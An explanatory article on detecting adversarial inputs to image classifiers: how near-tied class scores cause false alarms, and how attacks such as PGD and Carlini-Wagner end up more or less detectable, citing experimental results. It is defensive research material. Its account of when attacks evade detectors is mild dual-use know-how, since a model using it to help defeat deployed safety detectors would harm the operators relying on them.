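# Classifier uncertainty and false detections when separating adversarial from benign inputs

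## What does a detector of adversarial inputs decide, and when are class scores nearly tied?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. Most of the research concerns images. For example, a classifier might label an altered photograph of a stop sign as a yield sign, although a person would still see a stop sign. An input that nobody has altered to mislead the classifier is benign, even if the classifier mislabels it.

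One broad way to defend against adversarial inputs is to build a classifier that labels them correctly despite the alteration. The other is to leave the classifier alone and add a detector, a rule that accepts each input as benign or flags it as adversarial. What happens to a flagged input depends on the system. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, describe a set-up in which the classifier labels every accepted input but doesn't label flagged ones. A flagged input goes to a human reviewer in content moderation, prompts a second identity check in face recognition, and triggers a safe stop in a self-driving car. Flagging a harmless input therefore causes an unnecessary review, check or stop, though this usually does less harm than letting an attack through.

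A detector has access only to the submitted input and the classifier's response to it, not to the unaltered original. Many detectors rely on one part of that response, the scores the classifier gives to each class. These scores are hard to interpret when two classes have nearly equal scores.

### From scores to a label

Take a classifier with three classes (husky, wolf and cat) and give it a photograph of a husky. Its last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit. Suppose the logits are 4.0 for husky, 3.8 for wolf and 1.0 for cat. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, which people then treat as probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

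p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The three exponentials are 54.6, 44.7 and 2.7, which sum to 102.0, so the probabilities are 53.5%, 43.8% and 2.7%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the classifier's answer as the class with the largest softmax output. Here the top-one label is husky, with a softmax confidence of 53.5%, and the runner-up is wolf.

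The margin is the top score minus the runner-up's. Here it is 0.2 in logits, or 9.7 percentage points in probability. The logit margin determines the ratio between the two highest probabilities (*e*^0.2 ≈ 1.22, and 53.5 is 1.22 times 43.8), but not how much probability the remaining classes hold.

If blurring the photograph slightly lowers the husky logit by 0.15 and raises the wolf logit by 0.10, the probabilities become roughly 47% husky and 50% wolf. Each has moved by only about six points, but the label has changed. For a clearer photograph, with logits of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the same changes in logits leave husky far ahead of wolf, at 3.85 against 1.10.

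Kalita and Singh (2026) prove in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that an alteration can change the top-one label only if the margin is no larger than the movement of the winning logit plus the largest movement among the other logits. In the first photograph, those movements add up to 0.25, which is more than the margin of 0.2.

An input is a near tie when its margin is small compared with the score changes that a mild alteration causes. No fixed cutoff defines a near tie, because networks differ in the scale of their logits, and a photograph may be a near tie under heavy compression but not under a slight change of brightness.

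### How far an attack goes past the boundary

The class boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the top score, so the margin there is zero. An attack on a correctly classified image has to move it across this boundary, and attackers also want the change to be small. Carlini and Wagner measure its size in three ways: the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and the largest change to any single pixel value. Limits on the largest change are often written as fractions such as 8/255, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps.

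Four attacks recur in the literature on detectors, and they end up in different places:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes one change of a preset size. It neither aims to stop at the boundary nor goes on to raise confidence, so its result may lie just past the boundary or well beyond it.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and stops just past the boundary.
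- The Carlini-Wagner attack can do either. It has a setting for the lead that the wrong class must hold over the runner-up, and at the default of zero it stops just past the boundary.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) goes on to raise confidence in the wrong class, within its limit on the size of the change.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, varied the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0 to 4 and obtained adversarial examples with classifier confidence from about 50% to over 90%. At a setting of zero, a further slight change to the input may undo the misclassification, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out.

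An attack that stops just past the decision boundary produces a near tie, in which the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the correct one. An unaltered image of a husky that half resembles a wolf also produces a near tie, and the two cases can be impossible to tell apart by the margin alone.

### What detectors read

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, sort detectors by the signal they use, and the main division is into three families.

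Detectors in the first family read only the classifier's output on the submitted input. The simplest flags an input when its softmax confidence falls below a threshold. The detector in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) applies the threshold to logits instead. The survey *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) also lists a detector that feeds the logits to a small neural network trained to separate benign from adversarial inputs. The threshold rules add very little computation because the classifier still runs only once.

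Consistency detectors alter the input mildly, run the classifier again and flag the input if the output changes too much. An early one, by Liang and colleagues, reduces the number of distinct pixel intensities in the image, also smooths the image if it is visually complex, and flags it if this filtering changes the classifier's top label. The reasoning is that an adversarial alteration has to be small to escape notice, so a mild filter should disrupt it but preserve the content of a benign photograph.

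Other consistency detectors compare more than the label. Kalita and Singh study a score based on six altered copies of each image, made with a small rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. The score combines the share of alterations that leave the label unchanged with the average shift in confidence. Computing it takes seven runs of the classifier per image, and they measured a slowdown of about 8 to 15 times.

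Detectors in the third family use internal activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on its way to the logits. Such a detector might measure how far an input's activations are from those typical of the class the network chose. It can use information that never reaches the final scores. But because it is built around one network, it stops working properly when the owner replaces the classifier, which is the problem Vashagh and Razavi-Far set out to solve.

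These families are only one convenient way to group detectors. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, separate out detectors that attack the submitted input and measure how much change it takes to cross the class boundary. An adversarial example that has only just crossed the boundary needs less change than an ordinary photograph. But this is close to measuring the margin, so a benign input with nearly tied class scores would probably need little change too. Near ties affect these detectors and the first two families most directly, because all of them depend on the class scores or how those scores change.

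### Counting the errors

A detector can be right or wrong in two ways each. A true positive is an adversarial example that it flags, and a false negative is one that it accepts. A false positive is a benign input that it flags, and a true negative is one that it accepts. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful adversarial examples, meaning those that do fool the classifier. Researchers then report some of these ratios:

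- Recall, also called the detection rate or true-positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are adversarial.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags.

In an invented example, a detector flags any input whose logit margin falls below a threshold. It receives five benign inputs, with margins of 6.0, 4.1, 2.5, 0.8 and 0.4, and five adversarial examples, with margins of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.5 and 5.0.

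| Flag if margin is below | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 80% | 57% | 60% |

Raising the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign inputs, starting with the near ties, which have margins of 0.4 and 0.8. The adversarial example with a margin of 5.0, the kind PGD tends to produce, is missed at every threshold in the table. A threshold high enough to catch it would also flag four of the five benign inputs.

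Real detectors behave the same way. Liang and colleagues varied how coarsely their filter reduced the pixel intensities of photographs from the large image collection ImageNet, and tested each setting against the FGSM attack. The harshest filter, which left only two intensity levels, had a recall of 94.35% and a precision of 57.51%, so more than four alarms in ten were false. With ten levels, precision rose to 95.27% and recall fell to 66.84%. They judged six levels best because that setting had the highest F1 score, 88.11%. F1 is twice the product of recall and precision divided by their sum. It weighs the two equally, but an operator who can easily send flagged images to a reviewer might reasonably prefer the two-level filter for its higher recall.

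Each threshold gives a different pair of errors, so researchers also use a measure that does not depend on the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random benign one. In the invented example, the adversarial input has the smaller margin in 18 of the 25 possible adversarial-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.72, compared with 0.5 for random ranking.

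An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank benign inputs as more suspicious than adversarial ones. When Kalita and Singh treated low softmax confidence as the sign of an attack, the AUROC was 0.023 against PGD with a limit of 8/255, because the classifier was nearly always more confident on the attacked images than on the benign ones.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ a lot in how many benign inputs they flag at the recall an operator needs, because AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use, while a deployed detector runs at a single threshold. Precision is also an imperfect measure because it depends on how common attacks are among the inputs.

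### Low confidence, small margin and wrong label

A classifier can be unsure, have two classes nearly tied, or be wrong. These conditions overlap, but each can occur without the others.

A classifier can have low confidence in its top class and still favor it by a large margin. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes assigns 20% to the top class for one image and spreads the other 80% evenly over the remaining 999. Each of those gets about 0.08%, so the top class leads by about 250 to 1, a logit margin of about 5.5. For a second image, it might assign 50% to one class and 49% to the next, a logit margin of about 0.02. A detector that flags everything below 30% confidence would flag the first image and accept the second, even though only the second has nearly tied scores.

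The implication does hold in the other direction. If the top class has 90%, the runner-up has at most 10%, and the logit margin is at least 2.2. So high confidence rules out a very small margin, while low confidence leaves the matter open, and the more classes there are the wider it is open. (Whether a margin of 2.2 is safe still depends on how far the alteration moves the scores.)

Low confidence does not imply a wrong label either. Kalita and Singh trained the final layer of one network for only 50 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The network was right 79.3% of the time, but its average confidence was 25.5%. High-confidence errors also happen without an attacker. In their tests on unaltered images, each run had about 600 predictions with at least 90% confidence, and about 15 were wrong.

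A small margin is an imperfect sign of a wrong label. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, Kalita and Singh found that the margin separated correct from incorrect predictions on unaltered images with an AUROC of 0.874, almost the same as softmax confidence at 0.876. That is far better than chance, but many wrong predictions still have large margins, and many correct ones have small margins, as with the husky at the start.

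A wrong label does not imply an attack. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who wants any wrong label needs to change nothing in the other 20% of cases. Those inputs are benign, so a detector that flags one of them has produced a false positive, even though the person running the system may be glad of the alarm. Errors are more common when margins are small, so some of the false positives caused by near ties will be useful warnings of a wrong label, but a plain false-positive rate does not distinguish them from the rest.

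## Why does a near tie make a detector flag a harmless input?

A consistency detector flags some benign near ties because even a mild filter can change the scores enough to move the second-ranked class into first place. Liang and colleagues' 2017 detector is a simple example because it compares only the top label before and after filtering.

The strength of the filter depends on the image's entropy, a measure of how varied its pixel intensities are:

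H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

p_i is the share of pixels at intensity level i, out of 256 levels, and a color image's entropy is the average over its three channels. Entropy is low for a handwritten digit and high for a cluttered photograph. The filter reduces the image to two intensity levels if the entropy is below 4, four levels if it is between 4 and 5, and six if it is above 5. Above 5, it also smooths the image, replacing a pixel's rounded value with the average of the pixel and its neighbors wherever that average is closer to the original value.

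Simple images get fewer levels because an attacker has to change them more to fool a classifier. In one comparison, a digit needed a change at least 50 times as large as a color photograph did. But simple images get no smoothing, since blurring could erase the few details that identify a digit.

### A picture of mixed fruit

One benign image that the detector flagged showed various fruits and had the ImageNet label pineapple. GoogLeNet, the classifier in this case, gave pineapple 19.55%, lemon 10.85% and jackfruit 9.43%, and spread the other 60% over the remaining 997 classes. After filtering, pineapple dropped to 13.03%, jackfruit dropped to 8.03%, and lemon became the top class. Because pineapple had lost 6.5 percentage points, lemon needed to gain only about 2.2 to overtake it.

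Before filtering, pineapple's score was nearly twice lemon's, but the logit margin was only ln(19.55/10.85), or about 0.59, and the filter changed the margin by more than that. For comparison, GoogLeNet's top label for a photograph of a zebra scored 99.97%, so the runner-up had at most 0.03% and the logit margin was at least 8.1. The label stayed the same when Liang and colleagues converted the photograph to grayscale, resized it, compressed it or blurred it.

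They attribute the fruit false positive to the ambiguity of the picture, not to the classifier or the filter, and suggest inspecting perhaps five classes for such images. That explanation is slightly incomplete, because a milder filter might have kept pineapple as the top class, and so might a classifier that separated pineapples from lemons more clearly.

### How often it happened

Across all the tests of attacks made without knowledge of the detector, it flagged 461 of 21,673 benign images, or 2.13%. The rate differed greatly between photographs from ImageNet and images from MNIST, a collection of small grayscale handwritten digits. Liang and colleagues don't state how many benign images each test contained. They used equal numbers of benign and adversarial images overall, so the rates below are calculated on the assumption that each test did too.

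| Test | Benign images | False positives | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM with a limit of 0.1 | 450 | 24 | 5.3% |
| MNIST, FGSM with a limit of 0.3 | 4,028 | 32 | 0.8% |
| ImageNet, FGSM with a limit of 1/255, GoogLeNet | 939 | 88 | 9.4% |
| ImageNet, DeepFool, CaffeNet | 929 | 47 | 5.1% |
| All MNIST tests | 17,375 | 166 | 1.0% |
| All ImageNet tests | 4,298 | 295 | 6.9% |

The overall false alarm rate is low mainly because four-fifths of the benign images were digits. The detector raised false alarms about seven times as often on photographs.

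Photographs are probably more ambiguous than digits, but at least two other things changed between the datasets. The ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 classes and the digit classifiers among ten, so a photograph's top class has many more alternatives. The filter also reduces a digit to two levels, which removes little because the digit is already close to black and white, but it reduces a photograph to six levels and smooths it, which removes texture that the classifier may need. Liang and colleagues say that their experiments included "quite a few ambiguous images", but they don't count how many of the 461 false positives involved one. The fruit picture was probably not among the 461, because they used the pineapple photographs to tune the filter and tested it on zebras, pandas and cabs.

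The digit tests offer better evidence that near ties caused the false positives, because the classifier and the filter stayed the same. At a limit of 0.1, FGSM was weak and fooled the classifier on only 450 digits. At 0.4 it fooled the classifier on 4,351, but the number of false positives rose only from 24 to 32. Suppose the benign images in each test were the unaltered originals of the adversarial ones, as the equal totals suggest, and the stronger attack also worked on nearly all of the first 450. Then the detector flagged 5.3% of the digits that were easiest to attack and only about 0.2% of the others. Near ties would produce this pattern, because the digits that a weak attack can push across a class boundary are mostly those that were already close to one. This evidence is indirect, since nobody reported the margins of those digits.

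False positives may also be more common in ordinary use than the published rate suggests. In the GoogLeNet test with a limit of 1/255, the successful and failed attacks account for only 1,209 of the 1,489 test photographs. GoogLeNet probably mislabeled the other 280 before any attack. Mislabeled images tend to have small margins, so leaving them out would remove many of the benign images most likely to change label. The tests also reused the same 5,989 images, so the 461 false positives include repeats.

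### When can a label change?

Kalita and Singh's condition for a label change, which the husky photograph illustrated, holds for any filter and can be proved from the logits alone. Let *a* be the class with the top score, z_a its logit, Δ_a the change the filter makes to that logit, and *m* the margin. Suppose that after filtering, some other class *b* has a logit at least as high as *a*'s.

1. The new score of *b* is at least the new score of *a*, so z_b + Δ_b ≥ z_a + Δ_a. Rearranged, this is z_a − z_b ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a. In words, *b* must have gained on *a* by at least the original gap between them.
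2. No class was closer to *a* than the runner-up was, so *m* ≤ z_a − z_b. Therefore *m* ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a.
3. The gain is greatest when the two logits move in opposite directions, so it can't exceed |Δ_a| + |Δ_b|.
4. For any two numbers *p* and *q*, (*p* + *q*)² ≤ 2(*p*² + *q*²), because the right side minus the left is (*p* − *q*)². So |Δ_a| + |Δ_b| is at most √2 times √(Δ_a² + Δ_b²).

Including the other classes can only make the sum of squares larger. If ‖Δ‖ is the size of the whole logit change (the square root of the sum of all the squared movements), the result is:

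*m* ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

A filter can change an image's label only if the margin between the top two logits is smaller than √2 times the size of the change in the logits. Suppose an image has logits of 2.1, 1.9 and 0.3, and a filter changes them by −0.15, +0.10 and 0. The margin is 0.2. The size of the change is √(0.0225 + 0.01), or 0.180, and √2 times that is 0.255. Since 0.2 is less than 0.255, the label can change. In this case it does, because the new logits are 1.95, 2.00 and 0.3, so the second class now has the highest logit.

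The same movements change the logits of another image from 6.0, 1.9 and 0.3 to 5.85, 2.00 and 0.3, so its label does not change. Its original margin is 4.1, about 16 times the 0.255 that the filter could overcome.

Satisfying the inequality is necessary for the label to change, but not sufficient. If the filter had moved the first image's logits by +0.15 and +0.10, the change would have had the same size, but both logits would have risen and the label would have stayed the same. Many benign near ties therefore pass a consistency detector. The fruit picture had a margin of 0.59, so the inequality implies that the filter changed its logits by at least 0.42 in total size. Changing the zebra's label would have required a change of at least 5.7.

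Near ties can also cause detectors that compare confidence instead of labels to flag harmless inputs. In the worked example, the probability of the original top class fell 5.8 points in the near tie, from 50.4% to 44.6%, but only 0.5 points in the clear case, from 98.0% to 97.5%. The logits changed by the same amounts in both cases, but softmax produced a much larger change in probability where the classes were close.

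### Do flips really fall on small margins?

The inequality involves the margin and the size of the logit change, but it doesn't show which matters more in practice. Labels might flip mainly on images with small margins, or mainly on images whose logits change a lot.

Kalita and Singh checked this with their six mild alterations in 84 runs. Each run used a network with fixed features learned from ImageNet and a newly trained last layer. In the convolutional networks, the size of the logit change was almost uncorrelated with the margin (rank correlation −0.02). Logits changed about as much for images with small margins as for images with large ones, so most flips occurred in images with small margins.

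They then sorted the images in each run into ten groups by margin. Within the same group, the logits of wrongly labeled images changed hardly more than those of correctly labeled ones. The size of the change separated the two with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance, and the AUROC was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. The test left out groups with fewer than five correct or five incorrect images, which probably excluded many groups with large margins, where errors are rare. But mild alterations seldom flip the labels of images with large margins anyway.

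So on benign images, a flip adds very little to what the margin already indicated. If two photographs have the same small margin and the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other, a filter is about equally likely to change either label. (The same inequality lets Kalita and Singh certify some labels as stable from the margin alone.)

*ADDMU* (2022) examined two leading detectors of adversarial text and concluded that they detected examples near the decision boundary, where the top two probabilities are close, rather than adversarial examples as such. Presumably, plenty of benign text also lies near the boundary, so these detectors would flag it too.

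### Some alterations flip far more labels than others

The size of the logit change depends heavily on the alteration. Kalita and Singh measured how often each alteration changed the top-one label, averaged over four convolutional networks. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 each contain photographs in ten classes, Intel-Scene contains scenes in six, and OCTMNIST contains retinal scans in four.

| Alteration | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Intel-Scene | OCTMNIST |
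|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2 degrees | 9.8% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Brightness raised by 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Slight random noise | 6.1% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 21.9% |
| Contrast raised by 10% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Slight blur | 9.1% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression | 21.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 2.3% |

These images were benign, so each figure is also the false-positive rate of a detector that applies that one alteration and flags any change of label. On CIFAR-10, a detector using JPEG compression would flag more than a fifth of benign images, while one using brightness would flag fewer than 3%. A detector that applied all six alterations and flagged an image if any of them changed the label would flag at least 21.7% of benign images.

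The alterations don't seem to have changed what the images show. A vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text) classified 360 altered and 60 unaltered images from the three photographic datasets without seeing the original labels, and it assigned the original class every time. No people checked the images.

A small change to the pixels can still change the classifier's scores substantially. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved the pixels only about half as far as the brightness change did, measured by Euclidean distance, but flipped nearly eight times as many labels. The best alteration also depends on the dataset. Compression was the worst choice on CIFAR-10 but almost the best on the retinal scans. (Rotation flipped no labels on the retinal scans, but only because a two-degree turn left every pixel of those tiny images in place.) Someone choosing a filter would need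 to measure its flip rate with their own classifier, on benign images from their own application.

### Where near ties come from

Many photographs contain more than one thing that a classifier could reasonably name. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) had people relabel 10,000 ImageNet photographs and found that more than a fifth contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. Classifiers were roughly ten percentage points less accurate on those photographs. The gap almost vanished when the label of any object in the picture counted as correct, so many of the apparent errors correctly named another object in the picture. In 650 of the 2,156 photographs with several objects, people also chose a different main object from the one in the official label.

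In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and found several valid labels for 33.3% of them. One photograph officially labeled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, all of them ImageNet classes. Earlier efforts found several valid labels for between 11.0% and 21.6% of images, so the figure depends a good deal on how thoroughly people look.

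A photograph of two objects isn't necessarily a near tie, because the classifier may heavily favor one of them. But there is some evidence that the second object often scores well. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) tested 315 ImageNet classifiers, most of them trained with a single label per image. For an image with three valid labels, for example, it compared those labels with the classifier's three highest-scoring classes. The classifiers often ranked several valid labels near the top, although some did so much better than others. They could also do this with unrelated objects pasted onto a black background, so they weren't relying only on which objects usually appear together. Some of these images are probably near ties in which the runner-up class is also an object in the picture.

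Even a picture of one object can produce a near tie if the classes overlap. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer", which Volkov and colleagues treat as equivalent. A classifier has no good basis for choosing between them, and if a filter changes its prediction from laptop to notebook computer, the detector will flag the image even though both predictions were correct. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes other classes as distinguishing between essentially identical groups of images.

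Some classes are different in principle but hard to tell apart in a photograph. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier. It also has two desert snakes, the Saharan horned viper and the sidewinder, that look nearly the same to a non-expert. Volkov and colleagues corrected the label on one snake photograph only after tracing it to a wildlife biologist in Utah. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that annotators in an earlier relabeling of ImageNet left about 6% of images unlabeled as ambiguous. If people can't agree on a label, a classifier may be right to give a small margin.

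Poor image quality can also shrink margins, because blur or noise hides details that distinguish the classes. Kalita and Singh set a high margin threshold using clean CIFAR-10 images, then added corruptions. Between 0.02% and 0.8% of the corrupted images exceeded the threshold, compared with 0.1% to 3.3% of clean images in the same runs. Very large margins therefore became rarer, but we can't tell from this how many images became near ties. Poor quality doesn't always shrink margins, either. On noisy versions of CIFAR-10, the average confidence of 14 fully trained networks was 38 percentage points higher than their accuracy, so many of their wrong labels probably weren't near ties.

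The last source is the classifier. A weak one may fail to separate classes that a better one tells apart easily. In Kalita and Singh's tests, more accurate networks usually changed their labels less often. On CIFAR-10, four convolutional networks with accuracies of 84% to 88% changed their labels for 7% to 10% of the alterations. Three vision transformers, a more recent kind of network, had accuracies of 93% to 95% and changed their labels for 4% to 6%.

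On the retinal scans, by contrast, retraining all the layers of one network, MobileNetV2, raised its accuracy from 65% to 74% but also raised its rate of label changes from about 8% to 19%. Before retraining, the network made many errors that stayed the same under every alteration. A better classifier will often reduce false positives from near ties, but an operator can't assume so without measuring the rate of label changes again.

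## When does uncertainty hide an attack, and when does it reveal one?

An attack can also go undetected when the image is ambiguous. Liang and colleagues used FGSM to alter a photograph labeled pineapple. GoogLeNet then classified it as a sea anemone with only 19.76% confidence, ahead of lemon at 12.32% and fig at 8.17%. After filtering, sea anemone was still the top class at 21.83%, followed by coral reef at 14.65% and jellyfish at 9.29%. The detector accepted the image because filtering had not changed the label.

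Before filtering, sea anemone led lemon by only 0.47 in logits, less than the 0.59 by which pineapple led in the benign fruit picture. A small margin makes a change of label possible but doesn't guarantee it. The filter changed the benign picture's label but not this one, because it raised coral reef and jellyfish while lowering lemon to 9.29% or less. Pineapple had at most 8.17% before filtering, so it was at least 0.88 behind sea anemone in logits, nearly twice as far as lemon.

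A consistency detector that compares labels catches an attack only if the filter lets some other class overtake the attacker's class. Any class would do, but it is usually the original one. Of the 20,590 adversarial examples that the detector flagged, 19,387 (94.16%) went back to their original label after filtering. In a clear photograph of a zebra, the stripes are still there after the attack, so zebra wins again once the filter has weakened the alteration. An ambiguous picture offers much less evidence for its original class, and weakening the alteration may not be enough. (Liang and colleagues blame ambiguity for this miss, but they don't report the photograph's scores before the attack.)

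The detector missed 1,083 of 21,673 adversarial examples, or 5.0%. The miss rate was 9.3% on ImageNet photographs and 3.9% on MNIST digits. More than half of the misses on photographs came from FGSM with a limit of 2/255. That test had the lowest recall, 78.90%. It also had the lowest share of flagged images in which the filter restored the original label, 75%. Ambiguity can't fully explain these results, because a larger alteration is harder to filter out of any image.

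The digit tests show both effects. The detector missed 8.9% of the FGSM examples when the alteration limit was 0.1, 4.1% when it was 0.2, and 6.3% when it was 0.4. The high rate at 0.1 probably comes from the same near ties that seem to have caused many of the false positives, and the rise at 0.4 probably comes from the size of the alteration.

### Small margins that make an attack easy to catch

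An attacked image can have a small margin between its top two classes even if the original was clear. When the Carlini-Wagner attack, at its default setting, alters a clear photograph of a zebra, the classifier usually still ranks zebra a close second, and almost any filter that weakens the alteration will return zebra to first place.

Liang and colleagues' detector caught all 573 Carlini-Wagner examples made from ImageNet photographs, including the 98 made with the Euclidean version at its default setting. It missed 71 of 1,696 DeepFool examples, or 4.2%, although DeepFool also stops just past the boundary. The two tests used different networks, and the Carlini-Wagner tests drew on only 100 randomly chosen photographs, few of which may have been ambiguous. Still, these results make it unlikely that low confidence alone hid the pineapple attack, and the weak support for pineapple matters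 more.

### Two findings that seem to conflict

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, found that adversarial examples with low confidence were harder to detect. Their detector reduces each activation from a late layer of the network to a code of one or two bits, and a second classifier compares the resulting pattern with patterns from benign and adversarial images. DeepFool examples sometimes evaded detection because their patterns were close to normal. Lu and colleagues report that if the attack continued and raised confidence in the wrong class, the pattern became more abnormal and the example became much easier to detect.

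Liang and colleagues found the opposite, though the effect was small. They attacked MNIST digits with the Carlini-Wagner method and raised its confidence setting, the lead in logits that the wrong class must reach:

| Confidence setting | Missed, out of 995 | Recall | Flagged digits that regained their original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 98.89% | 93.39% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 98.89% | 93.50% |
| 1 | 12 | 98.79% | 92.88% |
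| 2 | 16 | 98.39% | 91.62% |
| 4 | 36 | 96.38% | 90.30% |

Misses more than tripled, but the detector still caught over 96% of the attacks at the highest setting. On ImageNet, the same increase in confidence produced no misses. The sweep stops at 4, so it provides little evidence about attacks that go much further past the boundary.

Both findings can be true because the detectors measure different things. Lu and colleagues' detector checks for unusual activations, which tend to become more unusual when an attack raises confidence further. Liang and colleagues' detector checks whether filtering changes the label. If the wrong class leads by four logits, the filter has to close that gap before the label changes, but at a confidence setting of zero there is almost no gap to close.

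*MagNet* (2017) combines two defenses that use an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary images. The first rejects an input if the autoencoder reproduces it badly. The second gives the autoencoder's version to the classifier to try to recover the original label. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the first defense rejected high-confidence adversarial examples, and the second corrected low-confidence ones.

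High confidence also makes changes harder to detect for consistency detectors that compare probabilities. Suppose the wrong class leads the only other class by 10 logits before filtering and by 5 afterwards. The lead has halved, but softmax confidence has fallen only from 99.995% to 99.3%. A second detector in *MagNet*, which compares probabilities before and after the autoencoder, addresses this by dividing all the logits by a constant, called a temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 10, the confidences in the example become 73.1% and 62.2%, which are easy to tell apart.

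### Why low confidence is not a general alarm

Flagging low-confidence inputs can detect attacks that stop near the decision boundary. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) found that softmax-based scores caught Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool examples, which ended at low confidence. The same scores failed against PGD and a similar iterative attack, which produced confident errors.

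Kalita and Singh measured how badly confidence fails at detecting PGD attacks. They ran 14 publicly released CIFAR-10 networks three times each, with different test images, for 42 runs. In each run they attacked 500 images with ten steps of PGD, using no information about the detectors. The table gives the average AUROC for separating attacked images from clean ones at three limits on the change to any pixel value.

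| What the detector measures | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence (low is suspicious) | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency of the output under six alterations | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency of the output under slight noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Distance of the activations from those typical of a class | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Shift in the embedding under six alterations | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

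The embedding is the set of activations just before the layer that produces the logits. Measuring how much it shifts is also a consistency check, but it compares activations instead of labels and probabilities.

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, a randomly chosen clean image has lower confidence than a randomly chosen attacked one about 98% of the time. An operator who lowered the alarm threshold would still flag mostly clean images first. The result at 2/255 is less extreme, probably because the smaller limit left some attacked images near a decision boundary.

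No fixed rule about confidence will work against every attack, because the attacker decides how far to go past the boundary. Flagging high confidence instead of low confidence would raise the AUROC from 0.023 to 0.977 against PGD with a limit of 8/255. At 2/255, however, the AUROC would be only 0.630, and Carlini-Wagner examples that stop at the boundary would pass easily. The margin has the same weakness. The six-alteration consistency score beat both confidence and margin in all 42 runs at every limit.

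Kalita and Singh's table reproduces the 2017 disagreement within a single experiment. As the perturbation limit rose from 2/255 to 8/255 and the network classified the attacked images with more confidence, detection by the consistency score worsened from 0.829 to 0.726, while detection by the distance between activations improved from 0.723 to 0.875. This is fairly good evidence that the two earlier findings differed because of the detectors rather than the networks or datasets.

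The consistency score's performance also depends on how the image is altered. With slight noise alone, the score fell below chance at 4/255 and 8/255 because the noise usually changed the classifier's output less on attacked images than on clean ones. An attack can produce a wrong prediction that is more stable than an ordinary correct one. Smoothing works better because it partly removes the adversarial perturbation.

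The shift in the embedding was the best score at all three limits. One likely reason is that softmax confidence barely changes when one class is far ahead, while the activations can still change a lot. But these results come from one dataset of small images and one kind of attack. Kalita and Singh also showed that an attacker who knows about the consistency score can defeat it, though such attacks changed the label far less often.

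Results vary more with other kinds of alteration. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, slid a mask across CIFAR-10 images and found that the classifier's confidence varied more for adversarial examples than for the originals as the mask moved. Their detector was more than 62% accurate in most tests and reached 96.5% in the best one. If half the test images were adversarial, guessing would give 50%, so 62% is a weak result.

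### When confidence looks normal

A model's confidence can also be much the same on attacked and benign inputs. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) printed 60 patterned patches designed to make object detectors report objects that weren't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Volunteers photographed the patches in public places. The detectors' confidence in the false objects followed roughly the same distribution as their confidence in other detections.

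Braunegg and colleagues could still pick out many of the false objects by measuring how much the predicted class changed when they ran the system's last stages repeatedly, each time switching off a random half of the activations in one layer. The class changed more for predictions caused by patches. Many patches produced an object other than the intended one, so the researchers suggested that these predictions lay near class boundaries.

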